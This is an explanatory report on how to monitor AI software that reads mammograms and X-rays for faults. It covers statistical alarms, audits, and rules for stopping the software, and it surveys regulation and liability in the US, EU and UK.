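Suppose software normally flags 6% of women, and a change to the images raises this to 11%. A one-sided 5% test looks for a change in one direction and gives a false alarm in 5% of checks when nothing has changed. With 80% power, it detects a real change of the stated size four times out of five. The number of examinations needed is:

*n* = [1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

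Here *p*₀ is the normal rate and *p*₁ is the changed rate. If *p*₀ is 6% and *p*₁ is 11%, *n* is about 170. A clinic that screens 250 women a week reaches that number in four working days.

Repeating this test every week would produce a false alarm about every 20 weeks. A running total is better at detecting small, lasting changes. If the clinic normally flags 15 women a week, staff can start a total at zero and each week add the number of flags above 17 or subtract the number below 17, without letting the total drop below zero. They investigate when the total reaches 15. One week with 20 flags would add only 3, but five such weeks in a row would reach the limit. A second total should track unusually low counts, which are more dangerous because they may mean missed cancers.

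Statisticians call this method CUSUM. Noori and colleagues used it in Bern to track the difference in the program's accuracy between men and women. The score passed the alarm limit of 0.225 once, reaching 0.231, and then fell back. They attribute the alarm to small groups of patients. They had also estimated normal variation from only two 18-day periods, so such a narrow breach means little. A screening service should collect several months of scores before it relies on its limits, especially since Kelly and colleagues found that the mix of women varied substantially from week to week.

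Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, monitor their program, which scores mammograms from 1 to 10. For each month, they correlate the number of examinations at each score with the number in a reference set from the same software version, image type and machine make. A correlation of 1 means that the two distributions of scores have the same shape.

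The researchers applied this method to 36,581 results from four American centres. Over the whole period, the correlations ranged from 0.975 to 0.998. When the researchers deliberately used a reference from the wrong make of machine, the correlations dropped to between 0.36 and 0.83, so the method can detect a gross mismatch. They set the alarm limit at 0.95. One centre's correlation fell below that limit, to 0.923, in one month even with the right reference, although the researchers concluded that the software behaved as expected. The study did not use confirmed cancers, so it can't show whether an alarm that month would have been false. All the researchers worked for Therapixel, the software's maker.

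The method can also miss a serious fault, because the correlation depends mainly on the most common scores. Suppose the shares of women with scores from 1 to 10 are normally 30, 20, 14, 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 2%. If a fault gave a 1 to every woman who should have scored 9 or 10, the correlation would still be above 0.99. Aguilar and colleagues add a measure of how far the scores have moved, but in this example it would be only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Counting high scores would work much better, because in 200 examinations the service would expect eight scores of 9 or 10 and see none.

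Sensitivity can fall while the flag rate stays the same. Suppose the software flags 600 of 10,000 women, including 72 of the 80 with cancer. After a fault, it still flags 600 of 10,000, but only 40 of the 80 with cancer. The flag rate is still 6%, but sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 50%. The share of flagged women who have cancer has also fallen, from 12% to under 7%. The clinic would detect that drop after about 200 flags if it followed up every flagged woman, but women usually have no further tests if arbitrators overrule the flag.

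### Disagreement with human readers

Where people still read every examination, a service can quickly compare the software's results with their reports. It should count missed findings and false alarms separately, because the total rate of disagreement can obscure a drop in sensitivity. Suppose 100 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding, the radiologists report all 1,000 correctly, and the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The software and the radiologists disagree about 55 scans: 10 missed bleeds and 45 false alarms. If sensitivity drops to 80%, the total rises only to 65, but the number of missed bleeds doubles to 20.

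Clinicians' reasons for disagreeing with a system can be more useful than the number of times they disagree. In Montreal, clinicians gave 140 negative ratings over 13 weeks. They cited a missed finding in 41 and the wrong images or the wrong side of the body in 19. Those 19 ratings may point to a routing fault that one technician could fix.

Agreement can also rise because radiologists start to copy the software's errors, which leaves patients worse off. To keep this from distorting the comparison, at least some radiologists have to record an answer before they see the software's, and the service has to use that first answer.

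The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry based on such comparisons. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* explains that hospitals submit the software's results, details of the images and patients, and the text of radiologists' reports. A language model extracts the finding from each report, and the registry calculates how often the software's result matches that finding. Each hospital can then compare its rate with a national benchmark and with similar hospitals.

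This would have helped the Sheffield laboratory. But if a faulty update reaches every user of a product in the same week, the benchmark may shift along with each hospital's results, so hospitals also need to compare their results with their own past ones. The registry is also still limited. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported four health systems fully live, with dozens more preparing to join. ACR (2026) lists 12 uses, including detecting bleeding in the skull and assessing breast density, but not detecting cancer on mammograms.

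The college calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledges that language models make mistakes. Even a small error rate can distort the measured sensitivity. If the language model misreads 2% of the reports in the example above, it will label about 18 of the 900 scans without bleeding as positive. The software will appear to have missed most of these, so its measured sensitivity will be about 77% instead of 90%. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) tested nine language models on detecting bleeding from the reports of 29,766 head scans. The best two had an AUROC of 0.78, which is low for a reference standard.

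A hospital could still see trends if the error rate were constant. But it could mistake the effect of a new language model version for a change in the imaging software, so whenever the registry changes models, it should re-run old reports through the new one.

### Confirmed diagnoses and interval cancers

Sensitivity takes much longer to check than the flag rate. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% requires about 69 confirmed cancers. At eight cancers per 1,000 women, the clinic that screens 250 women a week would need about 8,600 examinations, which would take eight months. It would then have to wait for diagnoses, because the 69 must include cancers that the software missed.

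Counting only the cancers found at screening does not avoid the problem. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the detection rate falls from 7.2 to 6.4 per 1,000, and a clinic would need about 66,000 examinations to detect the drop. One clinic would take about five years to do that many, but 50 clinics pooling their figures would take under six weeks. Pooled detection rates would therefore be worth adding to a mammography registry.

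If a human reads independently of the software, the service can also check what share of the cancers found by the human the software flagged. The result is available once the biopsies are back. It overstates the software's sensitivity, because humans and software tend to miss the same faint cancers. Suppose that out of 80 cancers, the human finds 60, the software finds 64, and both find 54. The software appears to find 54 out of 60, or 90%, but it actually finds 64 out of 80, or 80%. A fall in the apparent figure is still a useful warning.

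Interval cancers can reveal errors that the human and the software both made, but by the time a service has counted them, it will probably have installed a newer version. The count is therefore a poor early warning. Each case is still worth reviewing, and someone should look up the score the software originally gave and check whether missed cases share a machine, a date or a type of tumour.

### Re-reading a sample of cleared cases

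Nash and colleagues point out that hospitals lose their usual audits of discrepancies when software reports normal X-rays on its own, because there are no human reports to compare with its results. They doubt that reports of harm can replace these audits, since people rarely report problems with medical devices. They propose checking a random sample of cleared X-rays instead.

As in the local test, if 3,000 cleared cases include no misses, we can be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000, because at that rate a sample of this size would have no misses only about 5% of the time. If they include one miss, the upper limit rises to about 1 in 630. Large faults show up much sooner. If the software starts to miss disease in 1 in 100 cleared patients, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one miss.

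In the silent trial at five NHS sites, the software cleared 12,422 X-rays in a year. At that rate, radiologists would need nearly two and a half years to re-read 3,000 X-rays if they checked a tenth of those cleared, and about a year if they checked a quarter. It makes sense to start with a large share, reduce it once the results are good, and increase it again after any update.

These limits assume that the auditor recognises every miss. If auditors would notice only 80% of misses, finding none in 3,000 cases shows that the true rate is below about 1 in 800. A second auditor helps, as does mixing the cleared cases into ordinary work so that auditors don't expect them to be normal.

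Random audit is weaker in mammography. In AITIC, standard reading found a cancer in about one of every 1,800 examinations that the software classed as low risk, so a sample of 3,000 would contain fewer than two on average. A doubling of that rate could easily go unnoticed. A service can find more of these cancers by taking extra cases from just below the threshold, where faint cancers are more likely. It should still choose part of the sample at random, because a fault can give an obviously abnormal image a very low score.

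### What imaging can borrow from laboratories

Laboratory staff regularly test analysers on control samples with known values, so they can find faults without waiting for diagnoses. Suppose a control for HbA1c should read 6.0 and normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under one common pair of rules, staff hold patients' results if a single control is more than three standard deviations from its target, or if two in a row are more than two standard deviations off in the same direction. With one control a day, they would usually detect a constant upward error of 0.3 within two days.

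Laboratories also join external quality schemes, in which an organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their results. The laboratories measure the samples without knowing the correct values. The comparison can reveal an error that a laboratory's own controls miss, for instance because staff set the control's target using an analyser that was already reading too high.

Imaging has no single equivalent, because the machine that makes the image and the software that reads it can fail separately. A service would need several checks:

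- To test the software, it can run the same few dozen stored images every morning. With an unchanged version, the scores should normally be identical.
- To test the X-ray machine, physicists can image a phantom, an object with known details inside, and measure contrast and sharpness. The AI software's own score for a plastic block may mean nothing.
- To compare clinics, an organiser could send all of them the same examinations with known outcomes. This would reveal a wrong version or setting, but not a difference between X-ray machines.
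- To test the whole chain, a service can compare returning women's new images with their old ones, scoring both with the current software. Most are healthy both times, so a large average change probably comes from the machine, although breasts also change with age.

The last check is like a laboratory's delta check, but it uses the average score of many women. It doesn't require diagnoses and could show within weeks how a new machine affects the scores.

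### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

Some statistical methods estimate sensitivity from the scores alone. If the software gives each woman a probability of cancer, and those probabilities are right on average, adding them up gives the expected number of cancers. Suppose the software flags 60 of 1,000 women, and the average probability is 12% for those women and 0.085% for the other 940. The expected number of cancers is 7.2 among the flagged women and 0.8 among the rest, so the estimated sensitivity is 90%.

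This can work when only the mix of patients changes, for instance because more older women attend. But the method assumes that the software's probabilities are correct, which is what the service most needs to check, and it fails when they become wrong. If a new image setting hides half the cancers from the software, the software will give the women with those cancers the same low probabilities as healthy women, and the estimate could stay near 90%.

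The same objection applies to comparisons with radiologists' reports, though less strongly because a separate reader writes them. A service can use all these methods as early warnings, but it should not report their results as measured accuracy or use them to postpone an audit.

### When to stop and what happens next

In PACS-AI, a program that breaches its limits for unfair performance goes back into silent mode for new tests, and the hospital restores the earlier version if the problem remains. A service needs to write similar rules for every signal before the software goes live, because the service will be under pressure to keep working when an alarm comes. The limits below are examples for the clinic that screens 250 women a week and flags about 15.

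| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| A stored test image gets a new score without a planned update, or results reach the wrong patient's record | Stop the software at once |
| Fewer than four or more than 26 flags in a week | Return those examinations to human readers the same day, then investigate |
| A running total of flags reaches its limit | Investigate within a week and re-read extra cleared cases |
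| An audit finds a serious miss | Review the case, and stop if a second has the same cause |

ACR's *First practice parameter for imaging AI* asks sites to set up a group of clinical, technical and compliance leaders and to keep an inventory of all their AI tools, including versions. Such a group is too slow to make the first decision to stop a tool, so any senior reader or radiographer on duty should be able to switch the software off. Only the group should be able to restart it. An unnecessary stop adds some reading time, but the wait for certainty in Wolverhampton lasted almost five weeks.

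A service that stops its software needs enough readers to take over the work. In MASAI, triage saved about 920 readings per 1,000 women. Without it, readers working at the English pace of two women a minute would need about eight more hours for every 1,000 women screened. At the five NHS sites, radiologists would have about 240 more chest X-rays to report each week if they stopped using software that had been clearing them on its own. A service can arrange cover with its own part-time readers or a neighbouring hospital, and should practise the switch once a year. If a screening programme still has too few readers, it can delay invitations by a few weeks, which is safer than issuing results its staff doubt.

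Staff then have to find the patients whose results may be wrong. The affected period runs from the last check the system passed to the moment it stopped, so daily checks can keep the list short. If that check was six weeks ago, the clinic has 1,500 women to consider. For each woman, it needs a record of the image, the machine, the software version, the threshold, the score and what the human reader decided. MedLog stores most of this in a fixed format and can store a link to the image instead of a copy. It also creates a record when the program starts, so failed runs are recorded too.

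To save space, some services keep detailed records only for unusual cases. Noori and colleagues warn that this can hide faults that develop slowly in cases that looked low-risk. Keeping a short record of every examination is feasible, since their New York site logged 2.9 million predictions in eight months.

If the software was at fault, the service can run the stored images through a corrected version and have people first read the images whose results change from clear to flagged. Human readers should also check a sample of the unchanged results, in case the correction is incomplete. If the images were faulty, the women need new ones, because re-running the old ones won't help. People with false positives also need to be traced, as did the patients wrongly treated for diabetes. The service should contact the patients and the doctors who acted on the results, and make any report the regulator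 requires.

Before the software returns to use, it has to pass the stored-image test and a silent run on new patients, even if the supplier describes the repair as minor. Restoring an old version is enough only if the new version caused the fault, not if a new X-ray machine did. Once the software passes both checks, the service can restart it one machine at a time, with a larger audit sample for the first few months. An update may change the normal flag rate, so staff should work out new alarm limits during the silent run and reset the running totals to zero.

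## Who is responsible and what the law requires

Stopping a faulty program does not determine who is responsible for the harm it has already done to patients. The table shows how four parties usually share the work of preventing such harm. The details vary by country, and the law is least settled when no human has read the case.

| Party | Before the software goes live | Once it is in use |
|---|---|---|
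| Manufacturer | Tests it, states its purpose and limits, and obtains authorisation | Controls updates, investigates faults and reports serious incidents |
| Hospital | Chooses a suitable product, tests it locally and trains staff | Monitors results, keeps records and stops the software if it fails |
| Clinician | Learns what the software can and cannot do | Applies independent judgement and reports errors |
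| Regulator | Reviews the manufacturer's evidence | Acts on incident reports and enforces the rules |

### United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and most imaging software falls in the middle one. Manufacturers of such software normally file a 510(k) notification, which must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The first product of a new type has nothing to be compared with, so it goes through a process called De Novo, in which the FDA sets requirements for the whole type. Later products can then use the 510(k) process, as PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* explains for software that detects and diagnoses lesions.

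Manufacturers usually support an image reader with a test on stored cases, sometimes along with a reader study, and don't normally have to show that patients do better. RSNA told the FDA that prospective trials are still scarce and that developers train most imaging models on old data alone. Clearance therefore shows that the software performed acceptably on selected cases, but not how well it will perform on a hospital's own machines.

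The FDA does scrutinize products before clearing them, though. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency reviewed several years of cleared products of one type. It had put every one of those submissions on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of these submissions came from manufacturers that already had a similar product on the market.

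On 1 April 2026, the FDA used this record to reject a petition from Harrison.ai, a software developer. The petition, which FDA (2025) published for comment, would have let some manufacturers skip the 510(k) step for four types of imaging software (detection, diagnosis, image analysis and triage). In return, according to ACR, they would have had to monitor their products after sale, tell users more about them and limit the number of sites. Most of the roughly 45 comments opposed the idea. AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* describes an earlier, broader proposal from January 2021, which the next administration blocked.

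The FDA disagreed with the petition's argument that radiologists readily notice when such software changes for the worse. A radiologist often can't tell whether a flag on a mammogram is true or false without a biopsy, and the software may already have contributed to a misdiagnosis by the time anyone finds out.

An update that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA. The agency suggested that manufacturers use a predetermined change control plan instead. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan with the product, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A plan might allow retraining on images from a new make of mammography machine, as long as sensitivity on a fixed test set falls by no more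 than two percentage points for any make. It would not allow software authorised as an aid to radiologists to start clearing women on its own, because that is a different intended use.

An update can meet its plan and still cause problems in a clinic. The newer version of Transpara, for instance, was better overall but moved some cancers out of the top risk group. A hospital should ask for the plan before buying, insist on notice of each update, and repeat its local tests after each one.

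After a device goes on sale, American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. These rules work better for a broken pump than for a missed tumour, which may not be discovered for years. In non-binding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA encouraged makers of AI devices to plan how they would monitor performance. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the limits of monitoring after sale among the agency's reasons for continuing to review such devices before sale.

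### European Union

European law puts software that informs a diagnosis in class IIa or higher. The software is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An outside body must assess products in all three classes. Nash and colleagues note that Oxipit's program was the first to obtain a class IIb certificate for reporting normal chest X-rays autonomously.

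An AI product that needs this outside assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties on risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

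The article does not require a person to confirm every result. It does require two people to confirm a match from some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, so the legislators could have written a similar rule for diagnosis but chose not to. Warning readers about automation bias is also a weak remedy by itself. The experiments on this bias give more support to controlling when readers see the software's answer.

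None of this applies to medical devices yet. Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the start was delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028, because the technical standards and the arrangements for assessing products are not ready. The earlier date of 2 December 2027 is for stand-alone systems on a separate list, such as software that screens job applicants.

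Medical devices may still be exempted from most of these duties. The industry body MedTech Europe (2026) had asked for the AI requirements to be moved into the existing device laws, and was disappointed when the deal of May 2026 kept both sets of rules. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes a separate European Commission proposal under which the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to devices, but manufacturers can't safely assume it will become law.

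### United Kingdom

In Britain, software that reports X-rays must be authorised and must also comply with separate rules on who may report them. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations require every examination to have an identified referrer, practitioner and operator. Nash and colleagues read them as requiring a human operator to sign the final report, which would prohibit autonomous reporting. A report must also evaluate what the image means for the patient, and software without access to the request form may be unable to do that. The regulations apply only to ionising radiation, so they do not restrict software that reads retinal photographs or electrocardiograms.

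Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which Nash and colleagues cite, also lets people refuse a decision that software makes alone if it affects them significantly, as a diagnosis may. A hospital would then need a human to make the decision for anyone who opts out. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrites that article, relaxing the rules for many automated decisions but keeping stricter ones for decisions based on health data. Under the Act, a decision is automated if no human had any "meaningful" involvement. A doctor who signs a list of results without looking at the images would probably not count as meaningfully involved.

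Wider reform is coming slowly. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up a national commission in September 2025, and its *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the commission's advice. New products would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation by performing well in practice. Monitoring would continue for as long as a product was in use, and the regulator would have stronger powers. According to HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*, the commission also wants oversight of autonomous systems to "mirror" the way healthcare professionals are assessed.

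The commission also found a gap in the rules for class I, the lowest class of devices, where manufacturers declare for themselves that they comply. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that many AI products are in this class. Incident reporting is patchy too. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* says many clinicians don't know that the Yellow Card scheme, Britain's system for reporting side effects and device faults, already covers AI devices.

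The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), and plans secondary legislation to change the definitions and classes. The acceptance itself did not change any law. Draft guidance on change control plans is due by December 2026, and a consultation on classification and a detailed roadmap are due by spring 2027, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). A working group will also clarify who is responsible for what. Hospitals that sign contracts before then will have to settle those responsibilities themselves.

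### Who pays when the software is wrong

The instructions for commercial radiology software typically make the clinician responsible for every decision that follows from its use. Nash and colleagues find it hard to see how this could apply to an autonomous system, since there may be no clinician who made the decision. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital, and there is no established framework for choosing between them.

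The best current guide to the law in England and Wales is a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers. It explains how existing law probably applies, but it does not bind the courts. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the statement to medicine. A clinician is generally not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what they did and that opinion has a logical basis. A clinician who doesn't understand the tool, or who fails to check its output properly, will find this harder to show.

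Failing to use software could also be negligent. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who ignores a system that is good at finding tumours. This risk seems remote in British breast screening while the country is still preparing the EDITH trial, but it will grow if the trial succeeds.

An NHS trust's duty of care to patients is non-delegable, so the trust remains responsible for competent use of the software even if a supplier made the mistake. Clyde & Co point out that the trust may be able to recover money from the developer through their contract or under a 1978 law on sharing liability, and advise trusts to negotiate strong indemnities when they buy software.

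When a program misses a patient's cancer, the patient is harmed, but a negligence claim may fail because nobody was careless. This could happen if the trust chose a well-tested program, trained its staff and monitored the results, and the radiologist's reliance on the program was reasonable. It could also happen if no radiologist was involved, unless the decision to leave the case unread was itself careless.

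The remaining route is product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. But the British law dates from 1987 and fits software badly. Clyde & Co suggest that a program might count as a product when built into an X-ray machine but not when sold separately. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed on 8 October 2026 that all software and AI systems should count. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) describes a further proposal for cases in which a defect is exceptionally hard to prove. The manufacturer would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or prove that the product was sound. The commission's final report is not due until late 2027.

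The EU is further ahead. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software however it is delivered, is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that courts will be able to order manufacturers to disclose evidence, and that courts will be able to presume a defect if manufacturers refuse. Northern Ireland must also adopt these rules, so patients there may soon have a claim that patients in England lack.

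Even then, one missed cancer won't prove that the software was defective. A program with a sensitivity of 90% misses one cancer in ten even when it works as advertised. The patient would probably need to show that it performed worse than people were entitled to expect, for instance because of a bad update. Showing this depends on the hospital having kept full records of the reading.

It is also uncertain how a court would judge a radiologist who disagreed with the software. In an American experiment published in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked people to judge, as jurors would, a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the software had flagged the abnormality than if the software had missed it too. Telling them how often the software was wrong reduced the effect. The participants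 read short written cases and didn't deliberate as a jury would, and English courts decide medical negligence claims without a jury. The size of the effect in a real case is therefore unknown.

The direction of the effect is still worrying, because people who overrule screening software are usually right. In the study by Warren and colleagues, arbitrators who overruled the program were right about 25 times out of 26, but only the women they were wrong about would have a reason to sue. A radiologist who feared being sued might start recalling everyone the program flagged.

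### Does a mandatory signature protect patients?

People who want to keep the human signature can point to software errors that people have corrected. In the Swedish records that Lindow and colleagues studied, doctors did not accept 41 of 77 false computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or flutter. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers who could see the software's marks still found more than a third of the cancers it had missed. A radiologist can also notice from the request form that a patient with a normal X-ray needs a CT scan.

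Patients want a human involved too. Nash and colleagues cite a survey by the Royal College of Radiologists in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. The national commission heard from more than 12,000 people and found that public support depended on meaningful human oversight. These views are a good reason for lawmakers to be careful, but they don't show that the oversight works.

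The opposing argument is that a signature mostly decides who gets blamed. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomes the commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink" for faults they can't realistically manage. She also argues that clearer liability would push developers towards safer designs. Her organisation has an interest in this. But the FDA, which has no such interest, also doubts that radiologists readily notice when software goes wrong, and the Swedish doctors who caught 41 false diagnoses also let 36 through.

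The software's 31 significant misses in the silent trial at five NHS sites give a rough idea of how many misses a radiologist's signature might catch. The radiologists reported all 31 without seeing the software's answer. If they had seen "normal" first, and this had weakened their reading as much as the software flagging nothing weakened the mammogram readers' performance in Taib and colleagues' experiment, they would have found about 17. If they had signed the reports without looking at the X-rays, they would have found none. The figure of 17 is guesswork because it applies a result from mammography to chest X-rays, but the number found depends on how the radiologists read the images, which a signature does not record.

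The critics are right about the signature, because if doctors must sign for images they have no time to read, patients still face the risks of autonomous reading and the doctors take the blame. But this does not show that human reading is useless. Where the law insists on a human, it would do better to require that the radiologist see the image and the request before the software's answer, have time to disagree, and record both opinions. That would give up most of the time the software was meant to save. If a country decides that the saving is worth the risk for some group of patients, it should openly drop the signature for them, require an audit of cleared cases, and make the hospital and the manufacturer liable for the misses.
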